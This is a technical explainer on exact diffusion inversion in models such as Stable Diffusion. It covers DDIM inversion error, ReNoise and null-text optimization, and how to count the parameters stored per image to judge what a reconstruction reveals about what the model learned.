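# Free parameters in exact diffusion inversion: judging what a reconstructed image shows about the model

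## Diffusion inversion and what a reconstruction is taken to show

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Diffusion inversion starts with an existing picture and looks for inputs from which the model will regenerate it. People usually use inversion for editing. Once a user has inputs for a photograph, they can change the caption and generate again while keeping much of the original scene. Researchers also treat inversion as evidence about the model. A near-perfect reconstruction can make it seem that the photograph, or at least the kind of thing it shows, must be stored in the network's weights.

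What a reconstructed image shows about the model depends on what had to be stored to regenerate it, because the image looks the same whether its content came from the model's weights or from the stored data. An image's code is everything specific to that image that must be stored to regenerate it, given the weights. The smallest code is one array of starting noise and a caption. Several methods that reconstruct images almost perfectly store more than this, and the additions are the code's auxiliary parameters. For example, null-text optimization stores tuned embeddings, and EDICT stores a second noise array.

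### How the model makes an image

A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed form of an image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that shrinks a 512×512 image to a latent of 64×64×4 numbers and a decoder that expands a latent back into an image. This round trip loses some detail even without diffusion. That loss is the autoencoder floor, and no inversion can reduce it without changing the latent or the decoder.

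Training needs noisy latents. Take a clean latent $z_0$, draw an array $\epsilon$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and mix the two:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 at $t=0$ to almost 0 at the last step $T$, so $z_T$ is nearly pure noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ takes the noisy latent, the step number and a caption embedding $c$, a list of vectors that a text encoder computes from the words. Training minimizes the squared distance between the denoiser's output and the true noise $\epsilon$, as described in the survey *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

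To generate, a sampler draws $z_T$ from a Gaussian and works down to $z_0$. The DDIM sampler (for "denoising diffusion implicit models") first turns the predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, into a guess at the clean latent, then mixes that guess with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\hat z_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+\hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

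A deterministic sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise is drawn, so the starting noise and the caption together determine the image. Stochastic samplers such as DDPM add a new noise array, called a noise map, at each step.

In practice the caption steers the image too weakly, and users strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. During training the denoiser sometimes gets an empty caption $\varnothing$ in place of the real one, so the same network can also predict noise without any text. Guidance extrapolates from the uncaptioned prediction towards the captioned one and beyond it:

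$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The guidance scale $w$ sets how far guidance moves the prediction made without the caption toward the one made with it. At $w=0$ the caption has no effect, at $w=1$ the result is the captioned prediction, and 7.5 is a standard setting for generation.

### Running the sampler backwards

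Write $r_t=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ for the ratio of noise to signal at step $t$. Substituting $\hat z_0$ into the DDIM step, dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}+(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

This equation is exact, but it can't be evaluated directly, because inversion starts from $z_{t-1}$ to find $z_t$, and the right-hand side already needs the denoiser's output at $z_t$. DDIM inversion instead evaluates the denoiser at the latent it has, $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$, and assumes that the prediction barely changes from one latent to the next. Some formulations also give the network the step number $t-1$ instead of $t$, which adds a little more mismatch. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) concludes that "inversion capability is distinct from true reversibility".

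The damage from one step is easy to write down. Invert $z_{t-1}$ to an estimate $z_t'$, run the sampler forward once, and the result misses $z_{t-1}$ by

$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t',t,c)\bigr].$$

The schedule fixes the factor in front, so the error depends on how much the prediction differs between neighbouring latents. Smaller steps bring these latents closer together. *FreeInv* (2025) points out that the error accumulates over the steps.

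Guidance makes the bracket larger. With $\tilde\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$, the mismatch becomes that of the uncaptioned prediction plus $w$ times that of the difference between the captioned and uncaptioned predictions. In *EDICT*, Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022) compared the two predictions and their difference across consecutive steps. Each prediction stayed almost perfectly aligned with its value one step earlier, but at the noisier steps the direction of their difference, which guidance multiplies by $w$, changed drastically from one step to the next.

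Wallace and colleagues also measured reconstruction error with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They used mean squared error on pixels scaled from −1 to 1. The autoencoder alone introduces an error of 0.015, which is the minimum for these reconstructions.

| Steps | DDIM inversion, no caption | DDIM inversion, caption and full guidance |
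|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.418 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.497 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.509 |

Without a caption, more steps bring the error close to the floor, as expected from the derivation, but with guidance, using twenty times as many steps increases the error. The difference term was better aligned at 200 steps than at 50, but large stretches of misalignment remained and accumulated over more steps.

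### Why a failed reconstruction proves little

Step size and guidance are not the whole story. In the limit of infinitely small steps the DDIM rule becomes a differential equation, the probability-flow ODE, which one can solve in either direction without loss. On that ideal path, any latent to which the model gives some density has its own starting noise and comes back perfectly. Real solvers sometimes miss badly all the same, and Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Instability in Diffusion ODEs*, attribute much of this to amplification. Let $G$ be the ideal map from starting noise to image and $J_G$ its matrix of derivatives. For a small error in direction $u$, their instability coefficient is

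$$\mathcal E_G(z,u)=\frac{\lVert J_G(z)\,u\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

Where the factor by which $G$ amplifies errors exceeds 1, an error in the inverted noise grows during reconstruction. The proposed cause is sparsity in the model's distribution. Because $G$, the map from noise to image, conserves probability, a patch of ordinary Gaussian noise that lands where the model places little density must spread over a far larger region, which stretches any error within the patch too.

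In their theorem on reconstruction error, if the coefficient exceeds $C$ along the line between the true and the estimated noise, then the worst-case bound on the error is at least $hM_2\,C(C-1)/(2\log C)$, where $h$ is the step size and $M_2$ bounds how sharply the path curves. The guarantee therefore deteriorates as $C$ grows, but this does not imply that any given image will fail. In a further theorem, the probability of instability approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, but the theorem assumes that every pixel pattern, including static, occurs among real images with density above some positive floor, which describes photographs poorly.

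The measurements are better evidence. Reconstruction error still rose with the coefficient on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX when using a second-order solver, which should reduce the error due to step size alone. On the Medium model, the fitted line rises from a root-mean-square error of about 0.04 at a coefficient of 200 to about 0.18 at 1,200. On the Large model, the fitted error would be 0.18 even at a coefficient of zero, so something else also contributes, and Zhang and colleagues do not rule out other sources of error.

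A bad reconstruction may therefore be a solver failure, and it does not show that the model lacks the image. It does carry a little information about the model, since Zhang and colleagues tie instability to low density under the model and read it as a sign of limited generalization. But one bad reconstruction isn't enough to tell whether the model gives the original image low density, or whether the operator used too few steps or left the guidance scale at 7.5. Before reporting a failure, an auditor should at least repeat the run without guidance and with a better solver.

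### ReNoise: more computation, the same code

One such solver needs no extra storage. Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNoise*, go back to the exact equation with $z_t$ on both sides and solve it by repeated substitution:

$$\frac{z_t^{(k+1)}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}=\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}+(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta\bigl(z_t^{(k)},t,c\bigr),\qquad z_t^{(0)}=z_{t-1}.$$

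One pass is ordinary DDIM inversion. Each further pass evaluates the denoiser at a better estimate of $z_t$, and if a pass leaves the latent unchanged, that latent is an exact inverse of the step. The estimates are not guaranteed to converge in general, but near a solution they do if $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(r_t-r_{t-1})$ times the norm of the denoiser's derivative stays below 1. Garibi and colleagues found that this condition held throughout their tests on the larger model SDXL. Convergence was not smooth, so they average the last few estimates.

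Extra passes at each inversion step improved reconstruction even when the total number of denoiser evaluations was held fixed. On 3,865 COCO images, with 100 evaluations for inversion and generation together, 50 plain inversion steps and 50 generation steps reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of pixel fidelity where higher is closer) of 26.0 dB. Twenty inversion steps with three extra passes each, followed by 20 generation steps, reached 29.9 dB. In both cases, the code was a starting noise and a caption.

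That economy lasts only while the sampler is deterministic. With a stochastic sampler, ReNoise also returns a noise map for every step, and these maps are auxiliary parameters. An ablation on SDXL Turbo, a model that generates in a few steps, shows their effect on reconstruction. Garibi and colleagues had noticed that accurate inversion can yield starting noise that gives poor edits, so they added a penalty that pushes the predicted noise towards Gaussian statistics. The penalty lowered PSNR from 21.5 to 18.4 dB. PSNR rose to 22.1 dB when they also adjusted the per-step noise maps to fit the image, so the lost fidelity was recovered through numbers stored for that one image.

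### Three claims that a good reconstruction is asked to support

The weakest claim is that some code yields this image. To establish it, one runs the code, compares the reconstruction error with the error from the autoencoder alone, and lists everything the code contains. This claim is enough for editing, but it is almost no evidence of what the model learned, because with an ideal solver such a code exists for any latent with nonzero density under the model, however low.

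A stronger claim is that the image comes from a code the model would plausibly sample. This requires the recovered noise to look like a draw from the sampler's Gaussian, and any auxiliary parameters to look like something the sampler could have produced. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee either. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, drew starting noise, used captionless pixel-space models to generate images of faces, bedrooms and churches from it, inverted the images, and compared the recovered noise with the original. They also generated images from points between the original and recovered noise, which should all give nearly the same picture if the two are close. Methods built on repeated substitution reconstructed images well but did badly on this interpolation test, while methods built on plain DDIM inversion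 did the reverse. Zeng and colleagues observed that the DDIM approximation is least accurate in the first inversion steps, nearest the clean image, even when 1,000 steps are used. They got the best results on both reconstruction and interpolation by replacing substitution with gradient descent for the first step alone.

A real photograph was not generated from sampled noise, so this comparison is not possible for it. One can only test the recovered noise vector indirectly, by comparing its length and the correlations between neighbouring entries with those of Gaussian draws. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for the claim.

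Another claim is that the model links the caption to this content, for instance that a painter's name still produces the painter's style. If so, the content should reappear with the same caption and fresh starting noise, and it should change or vanish when the caption changes and the rest of the code stays the same. A single reconstruction provides neither comparison. The accurate DDIM reconstructions in the COCO figures above were made without a caption, so they cannot be evidence of a link between words and pictures. Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion*, report reconstructions both with and without a prompt, because a prompt can hide errors in the inversion. The same comparison is useful here because if the reconstruction is equally good without the prompt, the prompt was not responsible for it.

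If the code can hold the image by itself, inversion succeeds equally well whether or not the model learned the content, so success is no evidence that it did. For example, if the denoiser outputs zero for every input, its prediction does not change between neighbouring latents, and DDIM inversion is exact. The "starting noise" it finds is the image's own latent multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, which is a faint copy when $\bar\alpha_T$ is small but not zero, and the sampler scales this copy back up. The reconstruction reaches the autoencoder floor even though the denoiser has learned nothing. The starting noise can carry the whole image, even without auxiliary parameters, because it has as many numbers as the latent.

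## How to count a code against the image

A code can store a whole image only if it contains enough numbers and the sampler can turn changes in those numbers into the right changes in the image. The five steps below check both conditions. They compare the stored count $k$, how many numbers the code contains, with the target dimension $d$, how many numbers the reconstruction has to match.

### 1. List everything kept for the image

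The code includes every file that the inversion produced and the sampler needs to regenerate the picture.

The list usually includes the starting noise and the caption, along with any tuned embeddings, noise maps or second latent. Fine-tuned weights and stored attention maps also count, but they are easier to overlook. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) mentions editing methods that fine-tune the network on the one photograph, and methods that record attention maps (how strongly the network relates parts of the image to each other and to the words) during inversion and inject them during generation. The definition of a code holds only the original weights fixed, so a fine-tuned copy of the network can add hundreds of millions of numbers.

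The pivot trajectory in null-text optimization doesn't count, because it is only a target for the optimization and the sampler doesn't need it afterwards. A setting that is the same for every image, such as a guidance scale of 7.5, also adds nothing per image. Noise that an inversion has computed counts in full, but if the noise came from a seeded random generator, only the seed counts. Similarly, the encoder can recompute a caption's embedding from the words, so a caption in Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds at most 77 token numbers. An optimized embedding generally matches no words, so the user has to store every entry.

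### 2. Choose the target

A 512×512 colour image has 512×512×3 = 786,432 pixel values. Its latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 64×64×4 = 16,384 values, one for every 48 pixel values.

For any method that leaves the autoencoder alone, the latent is the right target to count a code against, because a code that reproduces the latent needs no further information about the image. The decoder turns any latent into 786,432 pixel values, even without a trained denoiser. A starting noise of 16,384 numbers is about 2% of that count, and the decoder supplies the other 98%. *FlowOpt* (2025) applies the same logic to error measurements by marking the autoencoder floor on its plots of reconstruction quality for the image model FLUX.

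Pixels are the right target when a model generates pixels directly, like the face and bedroom models that Zeng and colleagues inverted. They are also right when a method adjusts the latent or the decoder to get below the autoencoder floor.

### 3. Divide the stored count by the target dimension

For the starting noise alone, $k/d = 16{,}384/16{,}384 = 1$. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 positions with 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers, which is 3.6 times the size of the latent. The noise and one optimized embedding together give a ratio of 4.6. It helps to report the two parts separately because some experimenters draw the noise from a seed and tune only the embedding, in which case the ratio is 3.6.

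The count has to be redone for newer models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Stable Diffusion 3. Its autoencoder still shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, but its latent has 16 channels instead of the older model's 4. Its text sequence has 154 positions with 4,096 numbers each.

| | SD 1.4, 512×512 | SD 3, 512×512 | SD 3, 1024×1024 |
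|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 786,432 | 786,432 | 3,145,728 |
| Latent values | 16,384 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Pixel values per latent value | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers in one text embedding | 59,136 | 630,784 | 630,784 |
| Embedding size ÷ latent size | 3.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

The embedding stays the same size when the image shrinks, so an optimized embedding has four times as many free parameters per latent value at 512×512 as at 1024×1024. Stable Diffusion 3 also receives a short pooled vector that summarizes the caption. If a method tunes this vector, its values count as free parameters too.

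FLUX.1 also has 16 latent channels, according to its developers' paper *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) reports that the model's main text encoder accepts up to 512 tokens, more than three times the 154 positions of Stable Diffusion 3. Sequence length can also vary between software pipelines, so an auditor should read the array shapes from the code that ran.

### 4. Count the equations that must hold at once

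Using the ratio $k/d$ assumes that the code has to satisfy $d$ equations, one for each latent value, but some methods impose many more. In null-text optimization, the sampler has to match a target latent from the pivot trajectory after every step. With 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, that makes 50×16,384 = 819,200 equations. If each step has its own embedding, 59,136 free numbers are available to satisfy that step's 16,384 equations. If all the steps share one embedding, the same 59,136 numbers have to satisfy all 819,200 equations, which gives about 0.07 free numbers per equation.

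*NULL-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* compares a single shared embedding with one embedding per sampling step. The shared embedding reconstructed the image accurately only after 7,500 optimization steps, which took about 30 minutes. With one embedding per sampling step, inversion took about a minute. The shared embedding could succeed because the final image imposes only 16,384 equations, and the sampler can miss the intermediate targets and still produce the right image. An auditor should therefore record both how many equations the image imposes and how many the method imposes.

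The same reasoning applies to one prompt embedding used with many noise draws. To regenerate an identical latent from each of $N$ draws, the embedding would have to satisfy $16{,}384N$ equations, which exceeds its 59,136 entries when $N$ is 4 or more. Generating the same subject in a new pose is a much looser requirement. The count also overstates the difficulty when equations are nearly redundant, as they may be at neighbouring steps.

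### 5. Bound the usable directions

Let $G(c)$ be the output that the sampler produces from code $c$. For a small change $\delta$ in the code,

$$G(c+\delta)\approx G(c)+J\,\delta,\qquad \operatorname{rank}J\le\min(k,d),$$

where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the code can move the output. The rank can't exceed the width of the narrowest stage that every change passes through. If an embedding affected the image only through a layer with 1,000 outputs, at most 1,000 directions would be available, however large the embedding was.

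The exact rank isn't very informative for neural networks, because a direction can count toward it and still have almost no effect. Researchers instead use a numerical rank, which leaves out directions that the matrix shrinks to almost nothing. The full matrix for one embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have nearly a billion entries, but iterative methods can find its strongest directions without writing it all out.

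Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, measured such a rank for the denoiser's guess at the clean image, differentiated with respect to the noisy image. In models trained on four datasets, the rank was below a tenth of the full dimension at middle noise levels and close to full near pure noise and near the clean image. This result doesn't bound what the starting noise can do. Rearranging the DDIM step gives

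$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t+b_t\,\hat z_0(z_t,t,c),\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-a_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The term $a_tz_t$ passes every detail of the noisy latent on to the next step, even where the guess $\hat z_0$ responds to few directions. A text embedding affects the next step only through $\hat z_0$, so it could have far fewer usable directions at one step than its 59,136 entries. Chen and colleagues differentiated with respect to the image, so their fraction doesn't apply to embeddings, and an auditor has to measure the Jacobian with respect to the embedding separately.

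### When the code is smaller than the target

A smooth map from $k$ numbers to $d$ numbers, with $k<d$, covers a set of measure zero, which means the set has no volume in $d$-dimensional space, just as a line has no area in a plane. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) gives the equivalent description that a point drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in the set.

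The proof is short. Cut a unit cube of codes into $\delta^{-k}$ small cubes of side $\delta$. If the map stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, the output of each small cube fits in a region of volume at most $C(L\delta)^d$, for some constant $C$. The total volume is then at most

$$\delta^{-k}\,C(L\delta)^d=C L^d\,\delta^{\,d-k},$$

which goes to zero as $\delta$ shrinks. Countably many unit cubes cover all possible codes, and countably many sets of zero volume still have zero volume.

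Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved a version of this result for generative adversarial networks (GANs), older image generators that typically expand a short random vector into a picture. Their lemma covers networks built from linear layers and simple pointwise functions. A diffusion sampler's attention layers also multiply activations together, but the volume argument still applies as long as the stretching factor is finite in every bounded region.

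The claim is false without some such limit on stretching. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a counterexample that splits the digits of one number among several. For example, 0.13579… could become 0.159… and 0.37…, and any pair of numbers can be made this way from one number with infinitely many digits. Real files have finitely many digits, but a programmer can still pack two 16-bit values into one 32-bit value, so the numbers in $k$ and $d$ should have the same precision. Counting bits instead of numbers avoids this problem.

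A linear example shows how a code with fewer numbers than the image can fail to reproduce it. Let $G(c_1,c_2)=(c_1,\,c_2,\,c_1+c_2)$, so that $k=2$ and $d=3$. A target has an exact code only if its third number is the sum of the first two. The target $(1,2,3)$ has the code $(1,2)$. The target $(1,2,0)$ has no exact code, and the closest output is $(0,1,1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

An exact reconstruction from a code with $k<d$ is therefore informative, because an image chosen without regard to the model would almost never have such a code. It suggests that training shaped the model's outputs around images of this kind, or that the model generated the image.

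The inference is weaker for real reconstructions because they are approximate, and a set with no volume can still pass close to every target, as a long enough thread can pass within a millimetre of every point in a box. It is also weaker because natural images are highly regular. Arjovsky and Bottou cite strong evidence that real data concentrate near a set of much lower dimension than the number of pixels. If most images nearly satisfied the sum rule in the example, the two-number code would fit most of them well, whether or not it was related to the particular image. Storing only the coarse, low-frequency part of a photograph also gives a recognizable copy with $k$ far below $d$ and no trained network. A reconstruction from a short code should therefore beat a generic compression scheme that stores equally many numbers before anyone attributes the difference to the model.

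### When the code is at least as large as the target

With $k\ge d$ the volume argument no longer applies, and every target may have a code. For example, if $G(c_1,c_2,c_3)=(c_1+c_3,\,c_2+c_3)$, the target $(5,-3)$ has infinitely many codes, including $(5,-3,0)$ and $(4,-4,1)$. As Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues point out, infinitely many noise sequences also reproduce the same image in the stochastic DDPM sampler, because it uses $T+1$ noise arrays, each as large as the output.

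A code with enough numbers can still fail to fit the image. Let $s=c_1+c_2+c_3$ and $G(c_1,c_2,c_3)=(s,2s)$. The code still has three numbers for two outputs, but the map has rank 1, and its closest output to $(5,-3)$ is about 5.8 away. In a nonlinear network, even full rank at one code guarantees only that the network can match targets close to that code's output.

When the code has at least as many free parameters as the image has dimensions ($k\ge d$), a successful reconstruction may mean that the model learned the content or that the code stored it. A failed reconstruction may reflect low rank or a poor optimizer.

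### Why the starting noise is already enough

The starting noise has $k=d$, and for an ideal deterministic sampler it can reach every target. Such a sampler follows the probability-flow ODE,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=v(z,t),$$

where $v$ combines the noise schedule with the denoiser's prediction. Assume that $v$ is locally Lipschitz, which means that within any bounded region its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Assume also that no path runs off to infinity before it reaches the end. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to the field, uses conditions of this kind. Exactly one path then passes through each point at each time.

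Two different starting noises can't produce the same latent, because their paths can't meet. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026) rely on this property in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* to detect changes in a stream of data, which requires an encoding that never merges two inputs. Every latent also has a starting noise, which is the point its path reaches at time $T$. Running the sampler back from that noise regenerates the latent. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), who named the probability flow ODE in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, accordingly write that it can encode "any datapoint".

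The latent of any picture therefore has a code before anyone adds an auxiliary parameter, even if the picture is a photograph taken after training ended, a square of static, or an image of a subject that developers tried to remove from the model. The argument does not require $v$ to come from a well-trained network. It also holds with guidance, for any fixed caption and guidance scale, because the guided prediction defines another $v$. The argument can fail if the training data lie on an infinitely thin set, because $v$ can then become unbounded as the noise level approaches zero. Samplers can avoid this by stopping at a small positive noise level.

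Two models can reconstruct the same image exactly from codes that are not equally plausible. Take an "image" that is a single number. Suppose one model has learned data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has learned data with mean 10 and the same spread. Their ideal maps from noise to data are $G_1(z)=z$ and $G_2(z)=z+10$. Both reproduce the value 10 exactly, the first from $z=10$ and the second from $z=0$. A standard Gaussian almost never produces a value near 10, so the first code is very unlikely, while the second is ordinary. Song and colleagues observe that, for a fixed noising process, the code a perfectly trained model assigns to an image depends only on the data distribution. So in principle we can infer something about what a model learned from the code's value, but not from the mere fact that a code exists.

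Unlike a diffusion model with exact inversion, a GAN that maps a short vector to a large picture has no exact code for most pictures. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) concludes that such a generator can't perform inversion in general. Finding a good code for a real photograph is therefore informative about a GAN in a way that it isn't about a diffusion model.

### What auxiliary parameters add

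Auxiliary parameters compensate for the ways a practical sampler falls short of the ideal one. They aren't needed for capacity, because the starting noise can already hold the image.

Guidance is one of these, especially in combination with large steps. In the rearranged DDIM step, the derivative with respect to the noisy latent is $a_tI+b_tJ_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_t$ is the Jacobian of $\hat z_0$. For an ideal denoiser, $J_t$ is a positive multiple of a covariance matrix, so it never reverses a direction, and the step stays one-to-one at any size as long as $a_t>0$. Guidance replaces $J_t$ with

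$$wJ_t^{\text{caption}}-(w-1)J_t^{\text{empty}}.$$

With $w$ above 1, the subtraction can cancel the contribution of $a_tI$ in some direction. A large guided step may then map two latents to the same point, or leave a latent with no predecessor. As the steps shrink, $b_t$ goes to zero and the problem disappears. Even when a guided step has an inverse, DDIM inversion only approximates it. Mokady and colleagues found that raising $w$ during DDIM inversion worsened the reconstruction and made the recovered noise less likely under a Gaussian. They therefore invert at $w=1$ and use tuned embeddings to compensate when generating at $w=7.5$.

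Auxiliary parameters also let a method take fewer steps. DDIM inversion is accurate only when the steps are small, so it needs many of them. *Variational Bayesian Imaging with an Efficient Surrogate Score-based Prior* (2023) reports that computing an accurate log-probability for one image, which requires solving the same ODE, takes hundreds to thousands of steps. A method that runs 50 steps can use auxiliary parameters to store corrections for the error from taking larger steps.

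Finite precision matters because the sampler amplifies small errors in the starting noise, which is the instability that Zhang and colleagues describe. Half-precision arithmetic rounds a number near 1 by up to about 0.0005. If the sampler amplified an error of that size by a factor of 1,000, it would grow to 0.5 along the affected direction. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues avoid this build-up by recomputing each latent from the noise map they have just extracted, so that later noise maps compensate for earlier rounding errors. Their reconstructions are exact to machine precision.

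You can't tell from the number of stored values how much of this capacity a method uses for repairs, because an array of tiny corrections has as many entries as one that contains the whole photograph.

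## Null-text optimization

Guidance causes most of the error in DDIM inversion. In COCO measurements by Wallace and colleagues, guided reconstruction at 50 steps had about 14 times the error of reconstruction without a caption. Turning guidance off would fix the reconstruction, but changing the caption would then alter the picture too little to be useful for editing. Mokady and colleagues keep the guidance scale at 7.5 and correct the error by optimizing the null embedding, the embedding of the empty caption, which the sampler uses for the uncaptioned half of every guided prediction.

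Null-text optimization tunes the null embedding, which leaves both the network and the caption unchanged. Fine-tuning the weights instead would mean keeping a copy of the whole network for each photograph. Tuning the caption's embedding around the same targets reconstructs the photograph about as well, but the tuned embedding no longer corresponds to readable words and gives poor edits.

### The algorithm

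The inputs are a photograph and a caption with embedding $c$.

1. Encode the photograph as $z_0$ and run DDIM inversion with the caption at $w=1$, keeping every latent along the way. These latents, $z^*_0,\dots,z^*_T$ with $T=50$, are the pivot trajectory.
2. Set $w=7.5$. Start the sampler at $\bar z_T=z^*_T$, and set the null embedding $\varnothing_T$ to the true embedding of the empty caption.
3. At step $t$, hold everything else fixed and adjust $\varnothing_t$ by gradient descent, with up to 10 updates, to reduce
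$$\bigl\lVert z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,c)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$
the squared distance between the next pivot and the latent that a guided DDIM step produces.
4. Take that DDIM step with the tuned embedding to get $\bar z_{t-1}$. Use $\varnothing_t$ as the initial value of $\varnothing_{t-1}$, and repeat down to $t=1$.

Each step starts from the latent that the sampler reached, even if that latent differs from the pivot. The method therefore fits each embedding to a latent that the sampler will reach again when it regenerates the picture, and later embeddings can correct errors left by earlier ones.

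The output is the starting noise $z^*_T$ and 50 tuned embeddings. Mokady and colleagues report that a run takes 40 to 120 seconds on one A100 GPU. At each step, they stop the updates once the mean squared difference falls below $10^{-5}$. That is a typical error of 0.003 per latent value, so the method is very accurate but not exact.

### Counting the code

The code contains 50 embeddings of 59,136 numbers each.

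| Code | Stored numbers | ÷ latent values | ÷ pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise alone | 16,384 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Starting noise and one shared null embedding | 75,520 | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| Starting noise and 50 null embeddings | 2,973,184 | 181.5 | 3.8 |

The embeddings contain 2,956,800 numbers, about 180 times as many as the latent. The whole code has almost four times as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values.

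This count assumes that the optimizer can change every entry and that every entry can affect the image. The empty caption consists of a start token, an end token and 75 padding tokens. Mokady and colleagues note that neither the text encoder nor the denoiser masks the padding, so all 77 positions reach the denoiser.

Hugging Face's *nulltxtinv wrapper*, a public implementation of the method, leaves the whole embedding free. The code enables gradients for all of it, passes it to the optimizer without a mask, saves a copy to a list after each sampling step, and returns the list with the starting noise. The wrapper is not the original release, but its learning rate and stopping rule follow the schedule that *Negative-prompt Inversion* (Miyake, Iohara and colleagues, 2023) took from the official code. In that schedule, the stopping tolerance grows by $2\times10^{-5}$ with each sampling step and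 ends near 0.001, which allows a typical error of 0.03 per latent value. The published description gives only the fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$, so an auditor should read the tolerance from the code that ran.

The optimizer uses much less than the full 2,956,800 numbers. A small change to one embedding can move the next latent in at most 16,384 independent directions, so at least 42,752 of the embedding's 59,136 directions have no first-order effect on that latent. Some of the embeddings also barely differ from that of the empty caption. When Miyake and colleagues ran the method on 100 COCO images, early stopping ended the updates almost at once in the noisiest steps. The text encoder could nearly reproduce the embeddings for those steps from an empty string, although the code still contains them.

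### How guidance gives the embedding its influence

Collecting the terms of the guidance formula gives

$$\tilde\epsilon=w\,\epsilon_\theta(\bar z_t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(\bar z_t,t,\varnothing_t),$$

and the DDIM step is

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\bar z_t-s_t\,\tilde\epsilon,\qquad s_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t-r_{t-1}).$$

The null embedding appears only in the last term of $\tilde\epsilon$, so

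$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial\varnothing_t}=-(1-w)\,s_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(\bar z_t,t,\varnothing_t)}{\partial\varnothing_t}.$$

At $w=1$ this derivative is zero, and all 2,956,800 numbers have no effect on the image. At $w=7.5$ the factor $1-w$ is −6.5, so if the embedding lowers the uncaptioned prediction by 0.02 at some position, the guided prediction there rises by 0.13. The guidance that makes DDIM inversion inaccurate therefore also lets small changes in the null embedding correct the error.

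For an audit, the guidance scale used for the final reconstruction matters as much as the list of stored files. If that scale was 1, the null embeddings had no effect on the reconstruction, even if the experimenters stored them.

### The ablation on COCO

Mokady and colleagues tested variants of the method on 100 image-caption pairs drawn at random from the COCO validation set. They plotted mean PSNR against the total number of updates, from 50 to 1,000 (1 to 20 per sampling step). Guided sampling from the plain DDIM inversion served as the lower reference, and the autoencoder's round trip served as the upper one because its error limits the PSNR that the method can reach. The full method came close to that limit after 500 updates, which took about two minutes. Its reconstructions were already good after 250 updates, which took one minute.

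In one variant, each photograph received a caption drawn at random from the dataset, and the optimization still converged to the autoencoder ceiling. An accurate null-text reconstruction therefore does not require a caption that describes the picture. If someone inverts a painting with the painter's name in the caption and gets a near-perfect copy, the copy is not evidence that the model connects the name with the style, because an unrelated caption would probably have worked too.

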